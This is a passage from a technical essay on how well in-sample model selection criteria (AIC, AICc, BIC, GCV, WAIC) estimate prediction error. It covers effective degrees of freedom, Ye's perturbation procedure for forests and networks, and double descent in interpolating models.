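new-input error = (n + 1)(n − 2) / [n(n − q − 2)]

The last formula comes from Leeb (2009), in *Conditional predictive inference post model selection*. For AIC, with its constant dropped, the expected value is

AIC = n[ψ((n − q − 1)/2) + ln(2/n)] + 2(q + 2)

where ψ is the digamma function, which gives the average logarithm of the residual sum of squares. The number of fitted parameters is q + 2, for the q inputs, the intercept and the noise variance.

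| Expected value | No inputs | 25 useless inputs | 40 useless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 0 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Adjusted R-squared | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training error | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Same-input error | 1.02 | 1.52 | 1.82 |
| New-input error | 1.02 | 2.13 | 6.12 |
| AIC | 2.0 | 15.2 | −7.5 |
| BIC | 5.8 | 66.8 | 72.8 |
| AICc | 2.2 | 83.9 | 508 |

The model with 40 useless inputs has an R-squared of 0.82, but its error on new inputs is six times that of the plain average. Adjusted R-squared averages zero for all three models. This is correct in the sense that the inputs account for none of the variance, but it doesn't show that one of the models predicts terribly. With 40 useless inputs, adjusted R-squared also varies a lot between datasets, with a standard deviation of about 0.42, and is positive slightly more than half the time.

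Comparing average AIC values correctly rules out the 25 useless inputs but wrongly selects the 40. In individual datasets, AIC is lower with the 40 inputs than with none about 63 per cent of the time, and lower with the 25 inputs than with none about 11 per cent of the time. Expected AIC rises until there are roughly half as many parameters as cases, and then falls. With 38 or more useless inputs, it is below the value for the plain average.

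AIC goes wrong here because 2k is a large-sample approximation. For a correct Gaussian regression, the exact correction on the same scale is

2nk / (n − k − 1)

For the three models, AIC's penalties are 4, 54 and 84, while the exact corrections are 4.3, 122.7 and 600. The exact correction grows this fast because the regression also estimates the noise variance. With 40 inputs, this estimate averages 0.18, while the squared error on fresh outcomes at the same input values averages 1.82. The log-likelihood divides the squared errors by the estimated variance, so fresh outcomes score very poorly.

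AICc uses the exact correction, since 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) simplifies to the same expression. *Correcting the corrected AIC* credits Hurvich and Tsai with showing in 1989 that AIC tends to overfit because its derivation relies on large-sample approximations. It also stresses that AICc still assumes the new cases have the same inputs as the training cases.

That assumption leaves out much of the error that useless inputs add. With 40 useless inputs, same-input error is 1.82 and new-input error is 6.12. The training inputs barely vary in some directions, so the data hardly constrain the fitted surface there, and predictions are erratic for new cases that lie further out in those directions. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that the new-input error of least squares is never below its same-input error for any input distribution, as long as the noise doesn't depend on the inputs. The result doesn't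 extend to every method, and heavily shrunk ridge regression can have lower new-input error than same-input error.

In the table, AICc and BIC are both lower for the plain average than for the models with useless inputs. But BIC can still favor useless inputs when there are enough of them, because its penalty, like AIC's, grows in proportion to the number of parameters, while the logarithm of the training error falls without limit. With 47 or 48 useless inputs, BIC's expected value is also lower than for the plain average.

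### Leeb's result for complex processes

Leeb (2008), in *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction*, studied a more realistic case than a model made only of noise. The inputs do affect the outcome, but there are too many of them for the sample size. Leeb cites as an example a study that predicted breast cancer recurrence from 70 genes, chosen from about 25,000 using 78 patients.

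In Leeb's theory, the outcome may depend on infinitely many inputs, and no candidate model has to be true. The inputs and noise are Gaussian, and the aim is to predict new cases with new inputs. To compare the criteria with the error of those predictions, Leeb divides AIC, AICc and BIC by n and takes the exponential. This puts the scores in units of squared error without changing how they rank the models. Akaike's earlier criterion, final prediction error (FPE), is already in those units.

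Each criterion then turns out to be close to the true new-input error multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of coefficients p and the number of cases n. With r = p/n, the factors are

AIC: e²ʳ(1 − r)²

FPE: (1 + r)(1 − r)

AICc: exp[2(p + 1)/(n − p − 2)] × (1 − r)²

BIC: nʳ(1 − r)²

A perfect criterion would have a factor of 1 for every model. With 1,000 cases the factors are

| Coefficients | AIC | FPE | AICc | BIC |
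|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.62 |
| 500 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.87 | 7.91 |
| 800 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 131 | 10.0 |

AIC and FPE understate the error of large models, and AICc and BIC overstate it. (Leeb describes BIC's factor as always above 1, but with 50 cases it drops below 1 from 40 coefficients on, in line with BIC's failure in the noise example.) The rankings go wrong because the factor changes with the size of the model; a factor that was the same for every model would leave them unchanged. For example, suppose a model with 100 coefficients has a true error of 2 and a model with 800 has a true error of 5. AIC scores them at about 1.98 and 0.99 on this scale, so it ranks the worse model first. BIC can err in the other direction. If a model with 500 coefficients has an error of 2 and one with 100 has an error of 5, BIC scores them at about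 15.8 and 8.1 and ranks the smaller, worse model first.

Leeb concludes that, when the best model has many parameters relative to the sample, the choice made by these criteria can be anything from satisfactory to "completely unreasonable", depending on quantities the analyst doesn't know. The simulations support this. In the first, with 700 cases and up to 600 coefficients, AICc picked a good model and BIC a poor one. In the second, with 1,300 cases and a few groups of strong coefficients among 1,000, AICc and BIC both picked good models. The third used the same sample size but spread the effects more evenly, so that the largest model was best. AIC and FPE did very well in that simulation, while AICc and BIC did badly. AIC did well partly because its light penalty on large models happened to suit that process.

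One in-sample score did track the true error in all three. Generalized cross-validation, despite its name, needs no held-out data:

GCV = (RSS/n) / (1 − p/n)²

In the noise example its expected values are 1.02, 2.08 and 5.56, close to the new-input errors of 1.02, 2.13 and 6.12. Some regression software reports a closely related score, which SAS's *The REG Procedure* lists as GMSEP. Its expected value in that example is exactly the new-input error. (The same page uses BIC for a different formula and SBC for the BIC described here.) In Rosset and Tibshirani's simulations, a score of this type estimated new-input error slightly better than leave-one-out cross-validation did.

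A score computed from the training data can therefore still be reliable. But GCV and GMSEP depend on a formula for least squares with a known number of coefficients, and the exact results assume Gaussian inputs. When Leeb searched greedily through about a million candidate models in the second and third simulations, GCV tended to understate the error of the more complex ones, because the search had selected for low training error. For a forest or a neural network, there may be no obvious value for p.

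### Where AIC works

AIC works well in the setting for which Akaike derived it. Leeb says that when p/n is small, AIC, AICc, FPE and GCV are essentially equivalent as estimates of new-input error, and the first row of the table above shows how close they are. With 5,000 cases instead of 50, the regression with 25 useless inputs would have an AIC penalty of 54 against an exact correction of 54.3, and its same-input and new-input errors would both be about 1.005. With that many cases, AIC's approximation would hold and the distinction between the two kinds of error would hardly matter.

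In that setting AIC also needs only one fit per model and uses every case for fitting. *Understanding AIC* notes that cross-validation can take a lot of computation when there are several settings to tune. In large samples, AIC ranks models that meet the conditions much as leave-one-out cross-validation would, so the extra computation would add little.

Many practical problems meet these conditions. Zhang and colleagues note that information criteria were developed for models the analyst fixes in advance, with relatively few, smoothly behaving parameters. They add that such models often predict better than forests and neural networks with only hundreds or thousands of cases. For example, an analyst who has 2,000 independent cases and is choosing among five regressions with at most ten coefficients each can use AIC with confidence.

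For Gaussian regressions, comparing AIC with AICc is a quick way to check whether the sample is large enough to rely on AIC's ranking. With 27 fitted parameters, the two differ by less than one unit only above about 1,540 cases. With 50 cases, they differ by 69 units for 27 parameters and by 516 for 42. If this gap is larger than the difference in AIC between the candidate models, the sample is too small.

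## Estimating the effective number of parameters

AICc and GCV both need a parameter count, and a random forest has no obvious one. Some software reports an AIC for such models anyway. In 2019 a member of an ecology mailing list asked whether R could compute AIC for random forests and neural networks, and the first reply was that many packages include it in their summaries. Elith (2019), in *Calculate AIC, DIC and BIC for models machine learning*, answered that these values are incorrect because the effective number of parameters in such models differs from the actual number.

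The effective number of parameters can be lower or higher than the model's parameter count. Rahmouni (2026), in *Information criteria as statistical complexity measures for AI models*, points out that a large neural network may behave like a small model if training restrains its weights, while a regression with a few inputs may behave like a large model if someone picked those inputs from a long list.

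### How closely predictions follow the noise

Suppose we could measure the outcomes again and again at the same inputs and refit the model each time. Sometimes case i's outcome would come out high by chance. If the model follows noise, its prediction for case i would then tend to be high as well. The effective number of parameters adds up this tendency over all the cases:

effective number of parameters = (1/σ²) Σᵢ Cov(f̂(xᵢ), yᵢ)

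Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together, and σ² is the noise variance. Statisticians usually call the result the effective degrees of freedom.

This definition is useful because it gives the optimism exactly. Let μᵢ be the true mean of the outcome at xᵢ. The expected squared error on a fresh outcome is σ² + E(μᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))². On the training outcome it is the same, minus 2 Cov(f̂(xᵢ), yᵢ), because the prediction has moved towards that outcome. Averaging the difference over the cases gives

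same-input error − expected training error = (2σ²/n) × effective number of parameters

Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, give this proof and credit the result to Bradley Efron (1986). The result holds for any fitting method, including a forest.

The count is easy to find when each prediction is a weighted sum of the outcomes and the weights depend only on the inputs. The covariance then comes only from the weight on the case's own outcome, so the effective number of parameters is the sum of those weights. If we predict the mean for everyone, each case has a weight of 1/n on its own outcome, and the n weights add up to 1. For least squares they add up to p, the number of coefficients. (AIC's k is one higher because it also counts the noise variance.)

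A nearest-neighbour rule that averages the m closest training cases, including the case itself, gives each outcome a weight of 1/m in its own prediction. The effective number of parameters is therefore n/m. With 100 cases and 5 neighbours it is 20, even though the rule has no coefficients, so the training error understates the same-input error by 0.4σ².

Shrinkage makes the effective number of parameters smaller than the number of coefficients. Wang, Zhao and Fan (2023), in *Degrees of Freedom*, calculate the effective number for smoothing splines, which penalize a curve for bending. With 100 cases, such a spline has 104 coefficients, but its effective number of parameters was 7.3 with a light penalty and 3.0 with a penalty 100 times heavier.

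### The cost of searching

Searching among inputs has the opposite effect. Suppose an analyst has 20 candidate inputs that are uncorrelated with one another and unrelated to the outcome, and the outcome's true mean is zero. The analyst keeps the input that fits best and estimates its slope, so the final formula has one parameter.

For a single input chosen in advance, the summed covariance equals the average drop in the residual sum of squares. If the noise is Gaussian, this drop divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has mean 1. If the analyst picks the best of 20 inputs, the drop is the largest of 20 such values, which averages about 4.9, so the one-slope formula behaves as if it had about 4.9 parameters. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, credits Jianming Ye with the general result for any number of inputs kept.

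AIC's penalty for the slope is 2, but the correct penalty is about 9.8. If the noise variance is known, the larger penalty reduces the chance of accepting at least one of the 20 useless inputs from 97 per cent to about 3 per cent.

Searching a longer list of candidate inputs adds more effective parameters. Tibshirani gives an exact formula for the effective number of parameters when an analyst keeps every input whose contribution exceeds a fixed threshold. With 100 useless inputs and AIC's threshold of 2, the analyst would keep about 16 inputs on average, but the effective number of parameters would be about 57.

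Searching for the best subset of inputs raises the effective number of parameters above the number of coefficients in the chosen model. In Tibshirani's simulation with 20 cases and 10 inputs, ordinary subset selection used about 9 effective parameters to produce a model with slightly fewer than 3 coefficients on average. The lasso, a regression method that selects inputs but also shrinks their coefficients towards zero, avoids this inflation. Its effective number of parameters is the average number of inputs it selects, because the shrinkage exactly offsets the effect of the search.

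Decision trees search at every step. A tree splits the cases in two at some value of one input, splits each group again, and predicts the average outcome in each final group, or leaf. With 100 cases there are 99 places to split on each input, and the algorithm takes the best one. Wang and colleagues estimated the effective number of parameters by simulation:

| Leaves | 1 input | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
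|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 18.4 | 21.6 |
| 8 | 19.8 | 30.1 | 35.0 |
| 16 | 29.0 | 42.1 | 48.5 |

A tree with two leaves estimates two averages and one split point, but if it searches 10 inputs to choose the split, it has about 10 effective parameters.

Software for multivariate adaptive regression splines, which build a surface from bent lines, usually adds 2 or 3 parameters to the count for each bend to account for the search over possible bends. Wang and colleagues found that this default did not match the actual count. Correcting it improved predictions, especially with many inputs, though choosing the penalty by ten-fold cross-validation did slightly better.

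Boosting has the same problem. It builds a model in many small steps, each of which fits what the earlier steps left unexplained. One proposed formula for its effective number of parameters treated the steps as if the analyst had fixed them in advance. Hastie's *Comment* (2008) showed that this formula badly underestimated the true number in two examples. *Rejoinder* (2008), a reply by the formula's proposers, acknowledges that it does not account for the search involved in choosing each step.

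### When the count exceeds the size of the model

Janson and colleagues show that a model chosen from among ten inputs can have more than ten effective parameters. In their simplest example there are two outcomes, both with a true mean of 10,000 and a noise variance of 1. The model may estimate one of them freely but must predict zero for the other, so least squares estimates the larger one. This model has about 5,630 effective parameters, while a model that estimated both outcomes freely would have 2.

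This happens because the noise determines which outcome is larger, and a tiny change in one outcome can move its prediction from 0 to 10,000. The huge count still gives the correct optimism, about 11,000 in total squared error, but this correction is negligible relative to the model's total squared error of about 100 million.

Janson and colleagues also tried a few randomly generated datasets and found a less artificial example, with 50 cases and 15 inputs. For several of the smaller models that subset selection chose, the effective number of parameters was above 15, the number for the model with every input. They conclude that the effective number of parameters measures optimism and that we shouldn't read it as a model's size or flexibility. It also depends on the true means, so it can differ between datasets even when the fitting method is the same.

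### Ye's procedure

For most flexible models there is no formula for the covariance. In 1998 Ye proposed a way to estimate it by computer, which works for any method that someone can rerun. Ye called the result the generalized degrees of freedom. Elder (2003), in *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles*, describes the steps:

1. Add a small amount of random noise to every training outcome and leave the inputs alone. Elder used noise with half the standard deviation of the noise already in the data.
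2. Rerun the whole modelling procedure on the altered outcomes, including any search for inputs or settings, and record the new prediction for each training case.
3. Repeat the first two steps, for example 50 times.
4. For each case, fit a straight line to its predictions plotted against its altered outcomes. The slope shows how far the prediction moves when the outcome moves by one unit.
5. Add up the slopes over all the cases.

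With the nearest-neighbour rule above, every slope is 0.2, so the 100 slopes add up to 20. For Gaussian noise, the average slope equals the covariance divided by σ², so the procedure estimates the quantity in the definition. The estimate accounts for the search over inputs only if step 2 repeats that search. Someone who chooses the inputs first and then perturbs the final regression will just get the number of coefficients.

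Elder applied the procedure to 100 noisy cases from a surface with two inputs. For single trees, the effective number of parameters rose by about 3.7 per split. For an average of five trees, each fitted to a random resample of the data, it rose by only 3.05 for each split allowed per tree, so the average was less responsive to noise even though it contained five times as many splits. When the search also included eight useless inputs, the increases were 4.96 for single trees and 4.15 for the average.

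### Tests on forests, networks and boosted trees

In *Computing AIC for black-box models using Generalised Degrees of Freedom*, Hauenstein, Dormann and Wood (2016) tested whether Ye's count makes AICc usable for machine-learning models. They used two simulated datasets, one with numerical outcomes and one with yes-or-no outcomes, and two real datasets on where sperm whales and red foxes occur. They fitted a regression, a regression with smooth curves, a random forest, a neural network and boosted trees to each dataset.

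They compared Ye's count with one derived from cross-validation. AIC and cross-validation estimate nearly the same quantity in large samples, so the log-likelihood on the training data minus the cross-validated log-likelihood should be roughly the effective number of parameters. The table shows results for the numerical simulation and the fox data.

| Model | Simulation (250 cases): Ye | Simulation: cross-validation | Foxes (12,722 cases): Ye | Foxes: cross-validation |
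|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 15.1 | 16.7 | 7.9 | 37.4 |
| Smooth curves | 10.0 | 10.7 | 9.0 | 37.1 |
| Random forest | −0.04 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 31.7 |
| Neural network | 58.7 | 69.4 | 50.3 | 64.2 |
| Boosted trees | 38.5 | 45.1 | 59.0 | 54.6 |

Ye's count of effective parameters was right for the regressions, which have 15 and 8 coefficients. In the simulation, the count was about 38 for 3,000 boosted trees and about 59 for a network with 43 weights.

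AICc with Ye's count chose the same best model as cross-validation in three of the four datasets: a regression for the numerical simulation and the whales, and the forest for the foxes. In all three, one model was far ahead of the others, so this is a fairly easy test. In the yes-or-no simulation the methods disagreed. AICc gave the regression 98 per cent of the support and the forest 2 per cent, while cross-validation gave them 47 and 50 per cent. (The paper also prints AICc's small-sample term without its factor of 2. If the calculations did the same, they undercharged the most complex models.)

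The forest's count of about zero is suspicious. Hauenstein and colleagues attribute it to the forest's own randomness, which they think outweighed the effect of the perturbations. But that randomness would make the slopes noisier without pulling their average towards zero. Each tree in a forest is fitted to a random resample that omits about 37 per cent of the cases. A likelier explanation is that the R package they used, by default, predicts each training case using only the trees that omitted it, so the prediction does not respond when that case's outcome is perturbed. If this happened, the forest's training score was already a held-out score, and its agreement with cross-validation is no evidence for Ye's method.

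The yes-or-no data caused a separate problem because we cannot perturb a yes-or-no outcome by adding a little noise, so we have to flip some outcomes instead. Flipping many at once destroys the pattern in the data, and flipping one at a time takes a very large number of refits. For the smooth-curve regression and the neural network, the estimate varied by a factor of two depending on how many outcomes were flipped at once. With numerical outcomes, the size of the perturbation made little difference.

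### Feed-forward networks with yes-or-no outcomes

Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, are more favourable to Ye's method. They studied feed-forward networks with one hidden layer and yes-or-no outcomes. To estimate the effective number of parameters, they flipped 10 per cent of the outcomes at a time, refitting the network each time, until they had flipped every outcome once. They did this 100 times and then computed the slopes.

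One simulation had 200 cases, with a yes outcome in 30 per cent of them on average, and inputs unrelated to the outcome. The networks varied in size and in weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights. Each figure below is an average over 100 simulated datasets with continuous inputs.

| Inputs | Hidden nodes | Weights | Weight decay | Ye's count | Count from cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
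| 2 | 2 | 9 | 0.01 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 31 | 0.01 | 49.7 | 79.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 31 | 0.1 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| 8 | 10 | 101 | 0.01 | 178.4 | 403.6 |
| 8 | 10 | 101 | 0.1 | 116.4 | 149.1 |

The number of weights was a poor guide to the effective number of parameters. The largest network had 101 weights but an effective count of 178, close to the number of cases. A network with 41 weights and two yes-or-no inputs had an effective count of 3.7, because the inputs have four possible combinations and the network can therefore make only four different predictions.

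Zhou and Landsittel conclude that Ye's count is more robust than the count from cross-validation. It did vary less, with a standard error of about 1 for the largest network with light decay, compared with 57 for the cross-validation count. A cross-validation count of 404 for 200 cases also makes no sense as a number of parameters. But it does show that the network predicted held-out cases extremely badly, which someone choosing a model needs to know.

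Their real example shows why this matters. The data are 189 births, and the networks predict low birth weight from facts about the mother. The paper doesn't compute AIC with Ye's count, but its figures are enough to do so for networks with two hidden nodes and a weight decay of 0.01:

| Model | AIC with Ye's count | −2 × cross-validated log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| No inputs | 236.6 | 234.6 |
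| Network with three selected inputs | 214.4 | 220.4 |
| Network with all eight inputs | 227.6 | 287.6 |

The two scores roughly agree on the small network, although its 220.4 is somewhat optimistic because the network was chosen by cross-validation from every subset of the inputs. They disagree about the network with all eight inputs, which scores 9 points better than the model with no inputs by AIC with Ye's count, but 53 points worse by cross-validation. AICc's extra penalty of about 13 points would put it 4 points behind the model with no inputs, which is the right order but still far from the cross-validated gap. The disagreement is partly because the log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and a large network trained on 189 cases makes many of them on new cases.

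### Refits, and the error that the count corrects

Ye's procedure needs many fits per model, while AIC needs only one. In the tests by Hauenstein and colleagues, Ye's count and ten-part cross-validation both stabilized after about 100 repetitions, which took 25,000 fits for Ye's count and 1,000 for cross-validation. The difference depends on the settings. Zhou and Landsittel used 1,000 fits per dataset for each method, and with numerical outcomes Elder perturbed every case at once and needed only 50 fits. But a single round of ten-part cross-validation takes 10 fits, and it scores the predictions directly, without a parameter count, an estimate of the noise variance or an AIC approximation.

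Hauenstein and colleagues recommend repeated cross-validation, arguing that if estimating the effective number of parameters takes many refits, there is no reason to prefer AIC's approximation to a direct estimate. Their argument is convincing for forests, networks and boosted trees, but it doesn't apply to nearest-neighbour rules, ridge regression or smoothing splines with settings fixed in advance, where the count comes from the weights of a single fit.

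Even an exact count of the effective parameters only adjusts training error to same-input error, because the covariance formula holds the inputs fixed. In the earlier example with 40 useless inputs, the count of 41 gives the correct same-input error, but that is less than a third of the new-input error.

Research on forests shows the same limitation. Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, found that forests have fewer effective parameters when each split may consider only a few randomly chosen inputs, and proposed this as the reason they do well on noisy data. *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance* (2024) tested that explanation by limiting the number of leaves per tree, which can lower the count by the same amount. The resulting ensembles did not beat plain averages of trees at any noise level, whereas forests with random splits did when the noise was heavy.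 *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) also reports that the count does not always track forests' accuracy, and proposes measuring separately how much a forest smooths at training inputs and at new ones. The count is least informative for models that reproduce every training outcome, since it is always n for them, however well they predict new cases.

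## Models that fit their training data exactly

An interpolating model reproduces every training outcome exactly. The simplest example is a one-nearest-neighbour rule, which interpolates because every training case is its own nearest neighbour. Fully grown trees often interpolate, and so do large neural networks after long training. Some of these models predict new cases well and others badly, but in-sample scores cannot show which.

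### Identical scores, different predictions

An interpolating model has a residual sum of squares (RSS) of zero, so its R-squared is 1. If the noise is Gaussian and the model estimates its variance, AIC contains the term n ln(RSS/n), which falls to minus infinity as RSS approaches zero. No finite penalty can offset that, so every interpolating model has an AIC and BIC of minus infinity, the best possible score. AICc doesn't help because it divides by n − k − 1, which is zero or negative once k reaches n − 1. Fixing the noise variance in advance keeps AIC finite, but then every interpolating model has the same likelihood, and AIC is lowest for the one with the fewest parameters.

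A perfect estimate of same-input error could not rank these models either. Suppose the outcome at xᵢ is its true mean plus noise εᵢ, and a fresh outcome ỹᵢ at the same input has the same mean plus independent noise ε̃ᵢ. The model predicts the training outcome yᵢ, so the mean cancels:

ỹᵢ − f̂(xᵢ) = ỹᵢ − yᵢ = ε̃ᵢ − εᵢ

E[(ε̃ᵢ − εᵢ)²] = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

The result depends only on the noise variance σ², so every interpolating model has a same-input error of 2σ², whatever its size or type.

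Models that fit their training data exactly can have very different errors on new inputs. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, gives an example with yes-or-no outcomes. One input with eight values determines the correct label, and sixteen other inputs are irrelevant. Random noise flips the label in 20 per cent of cases for half of those values and in 10 per cent for the other half, so even the best rule is wrong 15 per cent of the time. Nikolaou trained five models on 4,096 cases, and all five fitted the noisy labels almost perfectly.

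| Model | Error on new cases |
|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth rule | 15.1% |
| Random forest | 15.5% |
| Boosted trees | 21.4% |
| One nearest neighbour | 27.5% |
| Fully grown tree | 28.1% |

The memorize-and-smooth rule returns the stored label when a case's inputs exactly match those of a training case. Otherwise it takes a majority vote among the training cases with the same value of the useful input. New cases almost never match a stored one, so the memorized noise rarely affects their predictions. If new labels were drawn for the training inputs, all five models would be wrong about 25 per cent of the time.

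### Double descent

Double descent is a pattern in which error on new cases falls as a model gains parameters, rises to a peak near the point where the model can first fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. Curth shows it in a linear regression with 100 training cases. The outcome depends equally on 50 inputs, plus noise with a standard deviation of ½. Curth adds inputs to the regression, first the 50 useful ones and then irrelevant ones. With more than 100 inputs, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

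In Curth's results, double descent appears only in the new-input error. The same-input error follows an ordinary U-shape up to 100 inputs and is constant after that, as proved above. The table gives the expected errors in this setting when the inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution.

| Inputs used | Training error | Same-input error | New-input error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
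| 50 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 90 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 2.75 |
| 110 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.12 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.18 |

The error peaks when there are about as many inputs as cases because only one set of coefficients fits the data, and those coefficients must be extreme to pass through every noisy outcome. With 99 to 101 inputs, the expected error on new inputs is infinite. If the noise variance is fixed, AIC selects the worst of the interpolating regressions, the one with 100 inputs, because they all have zero training error and it has the fewest inputs. With more inputs, many sets of coefficients fit exactly, and the minimum-norm fit spreads the noise thinly over many coefficients.

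Error may not fall as low in the second descent as in the first. In this example, the best interpolating regression, with about 200 inputs, has twice the error of the regression on the 50 useful inputs. Nikolaou found a similar pattern in a classification task with 512 cases and 20 per cent label noise. Error exceeded that of the best possible rule by 3.4 percentage points with 64 features, about 33 points with 528, and 9.9 points with 4,096. Ridge regression with a small penalty had no peak in error.

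Curth argues that this is partly why double descent surprised statisticians, who had mostly studied same-input error.

### Bias at new inputs

Curth shows that the usual account of overfitting, in which a more flexible model has less bias and more estimation variance, can fail at new inputs, even for a nearest-neighbour rule. At a training input, a rule with one neighbour has no bias because it predicts from an outcome measured at exactly that input. Adding neighbours brings in outcomes from other inputs and usually increases the bias. At a new input, even the nearest neighbour is somewhere else, so the rule with one neighbour is biased too.

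Suppose the true outcome equals the input, the training inputs are 0 and 1, and the new input is 0.4. The nearest neighbour predicts 0, 0.4 too low, while the average of both neighbours is 0.5, only 0.1 too high. Averaging reduces the bias here because the neighbours lie on either side of the new input. If the true curve bends, averaging adds some bias. For example, if the outcome equals the square of the input, the nearest neighbour's prediction is 0.16 too low and the average is 0.34 too high.

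Curth simulated 100 training cases from a curved function of five inputs. As the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour rule increased, its bias at new inputs fell and then rose. From one to ten neighbours, bias and variance both fell, so there was no trade-off between them. Even with no noise in the outcomes, a rule with several neighbours predicted better at new inputs than the one-neighbour rule, which had zero error at the training inputs.

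Interpolation is more dangerous when new cases have the same inputs as training cases. Curth points out that this can happen in ordinary data if someone records a continuous quantity in a few categories, because people who differ then share the same recorded inputs.

### Counting parameters at new inputs

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, adapt the effective number of parameters to new inputs. Their method applies to models that predict with a weighted sum of the training outcomes. Let wᵢ(x) be the weight on training outcome i when the model predicts at input x. For J new inputs, the count is

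effective parameters at new inputs = (n/J) Σⱼ Σᵢ wᵢ(xⱼ)²

The formula squares the weights because, if each training outcome has noise variance σ², the prediction at x has variance σ² Σᵢ wᵢ(x)². At the training inputs, the formula gives the number of coefficients for ordinary least squares and n for any regression that interpolates. At new inputs, it can give different values for regressions that all interpolate. Curth explains that an interpolating forest behaves like a rule with one neighbour at its training inputs but with several neighbours elsewhere.

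Curth and colleagues used this count to re-examine a 2019 study by Belkin and colleagues, which reported double descent in trees, boosting and linear regression. In the tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues added leaves to a single tree until it could not grow any more, then added parameters by averaging more trees. Error is U-shaped or L-shaped in the number of leaves, and it falls and levels off as the number of trees increases. Joining these two ordinary curves creates the second descent. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

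The boosting experiment has the same explanation, but the explanation for regression is less obvious. Curth and colleagues prove that a minimum-norm fit with more inputs than cases is equivalent to compressing the inputs into n new ones, where n is the number of cases, without using the outcomes, and then running ordinary least squares on those n. Adding inputs beyond n therefore only changes the compressed inputs and doesn't add fitted coefficients. In their experiments, this improved the compressed inputs.

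When they plotted test error against the count at new inputs, the double descent curves folded back into U-shapes. But the count isn't an estimate of error, because it measures only the estimation variance. In the regression example above,

new-input error = σ² (1 + count/n) + bias²

The count is about 102 with 50 inputs and about 101 with 200, but the error is 0.51 with 50 inputs and 1.00 with 200. The fit with 200 inputs has a squared bias of 0.5 because the minimum-norm rule shrinks the useful coefficients and spreads part of their effect over useless ones. For trees, the formula also treats the weights as fixed, so it leaves out the flexibility added by searching for splits. Curth and colleagues limit their claim to methods other than deep networks.

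### Singular models, WAIC and WBIC

Neural networks are singular models, which is a problem even when they don't interpolate. A model is regular if different parameter values always give different predictions and the likelihood has a properly rounded peak at the true values. Otherwise it is singular. In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) explain that networks are singular partly because swapping two hidden nodes, together with their weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. Swapping does little harm by itself, since it only creates separate copies of the same peak. The flat directions in a network's likelihood are more damaging, and they also break a condition of AIC's derivation.

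Suppose a model predicts a × b × x, where a and b are parameters and the noise variance is known to be 1. Only the product ab affects the predictions, so the model fits noise no more than a one-parameter model would. AIC adds 4 for the two parameters, but the right correction is 2.

BIC goes wrong for a related reason. It approximates the average likelihood over the prior, which depends on how much of the prior fits the data. Suppose the true product ab is zero, the prior spreads a and b evenly between −1 and 1, x has a variance of 1, and there are 10,000 cases. Only products within about 0.01 of zero then fit the data. BIC's formula assumes that the data determine a and b separately with this precision, so that only 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent, of the prior fits. But a can take any value if b is close enough to zero, so about 5.6 per cent of the prior fits. On BIC's scale, the penalty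 should be about 5.8 instead of 18.4.

*Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) notes that BIC's approximation is known to be poor for singular models. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) gives the general large-sample formula, which replaces BIC's penalty of k ln n with 2λ ln n and a smaller term in ln ln n. Here λ depends on the shape of the flat region. It equals k/2 for a regular model and is usually hard to calculate for a singular one.

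One of Sumio Watanabe's two criteria for singular models, the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), replaces BIC and can be computed without knowing λ. It averages the negative log-likelihood over a posterior distribution in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/ln n to give the data less weight. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) proves that this average contains the correct λ ln n term, and that for regular models it approaches half of BIC as defined above.

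The widely applicable information criterion, WAIC, replaces AIC. The analyst draws many sets of parameter values from the posterior, the distribution of plausible values given the data, and calculates

WAIC = −2 Σᵢ ln(average of pᵢ over the draws) + 2 Σᵢ (variance of ln pᵢ over the draws)

where pᵢ is the probability that a draw gives to training outcome i. The second sum measures how much the draws disagree about the training outcomes, and replaces the count of parameters. In *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010), Watanabe showed that WAIC and Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation agree in large samples.

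Neither WAIC nor WBIC solves the problem for large networks that fit their training data exactly. Naganuma and colleagues consider WAIC too computationally demanding for these networks because it requires draws from the posterior. Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, point out that both criteria rely on having much more data than parameters, so they fail when parameters outnumber cases.

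### Takeuchi's criterion for very wide networks

Naganuma and colleagues looked for conditions under which a network behaves like a regular model. A very wide network can fit its training data while each weight moves only slightly from its random starting value. Its predictions are then almost linear in those small changes, which is called the neural tangent kernel regime. Naganuma and colleagues argue that in this regime training has a unique solution and Takeuchi's penalty gives the correct optimism.

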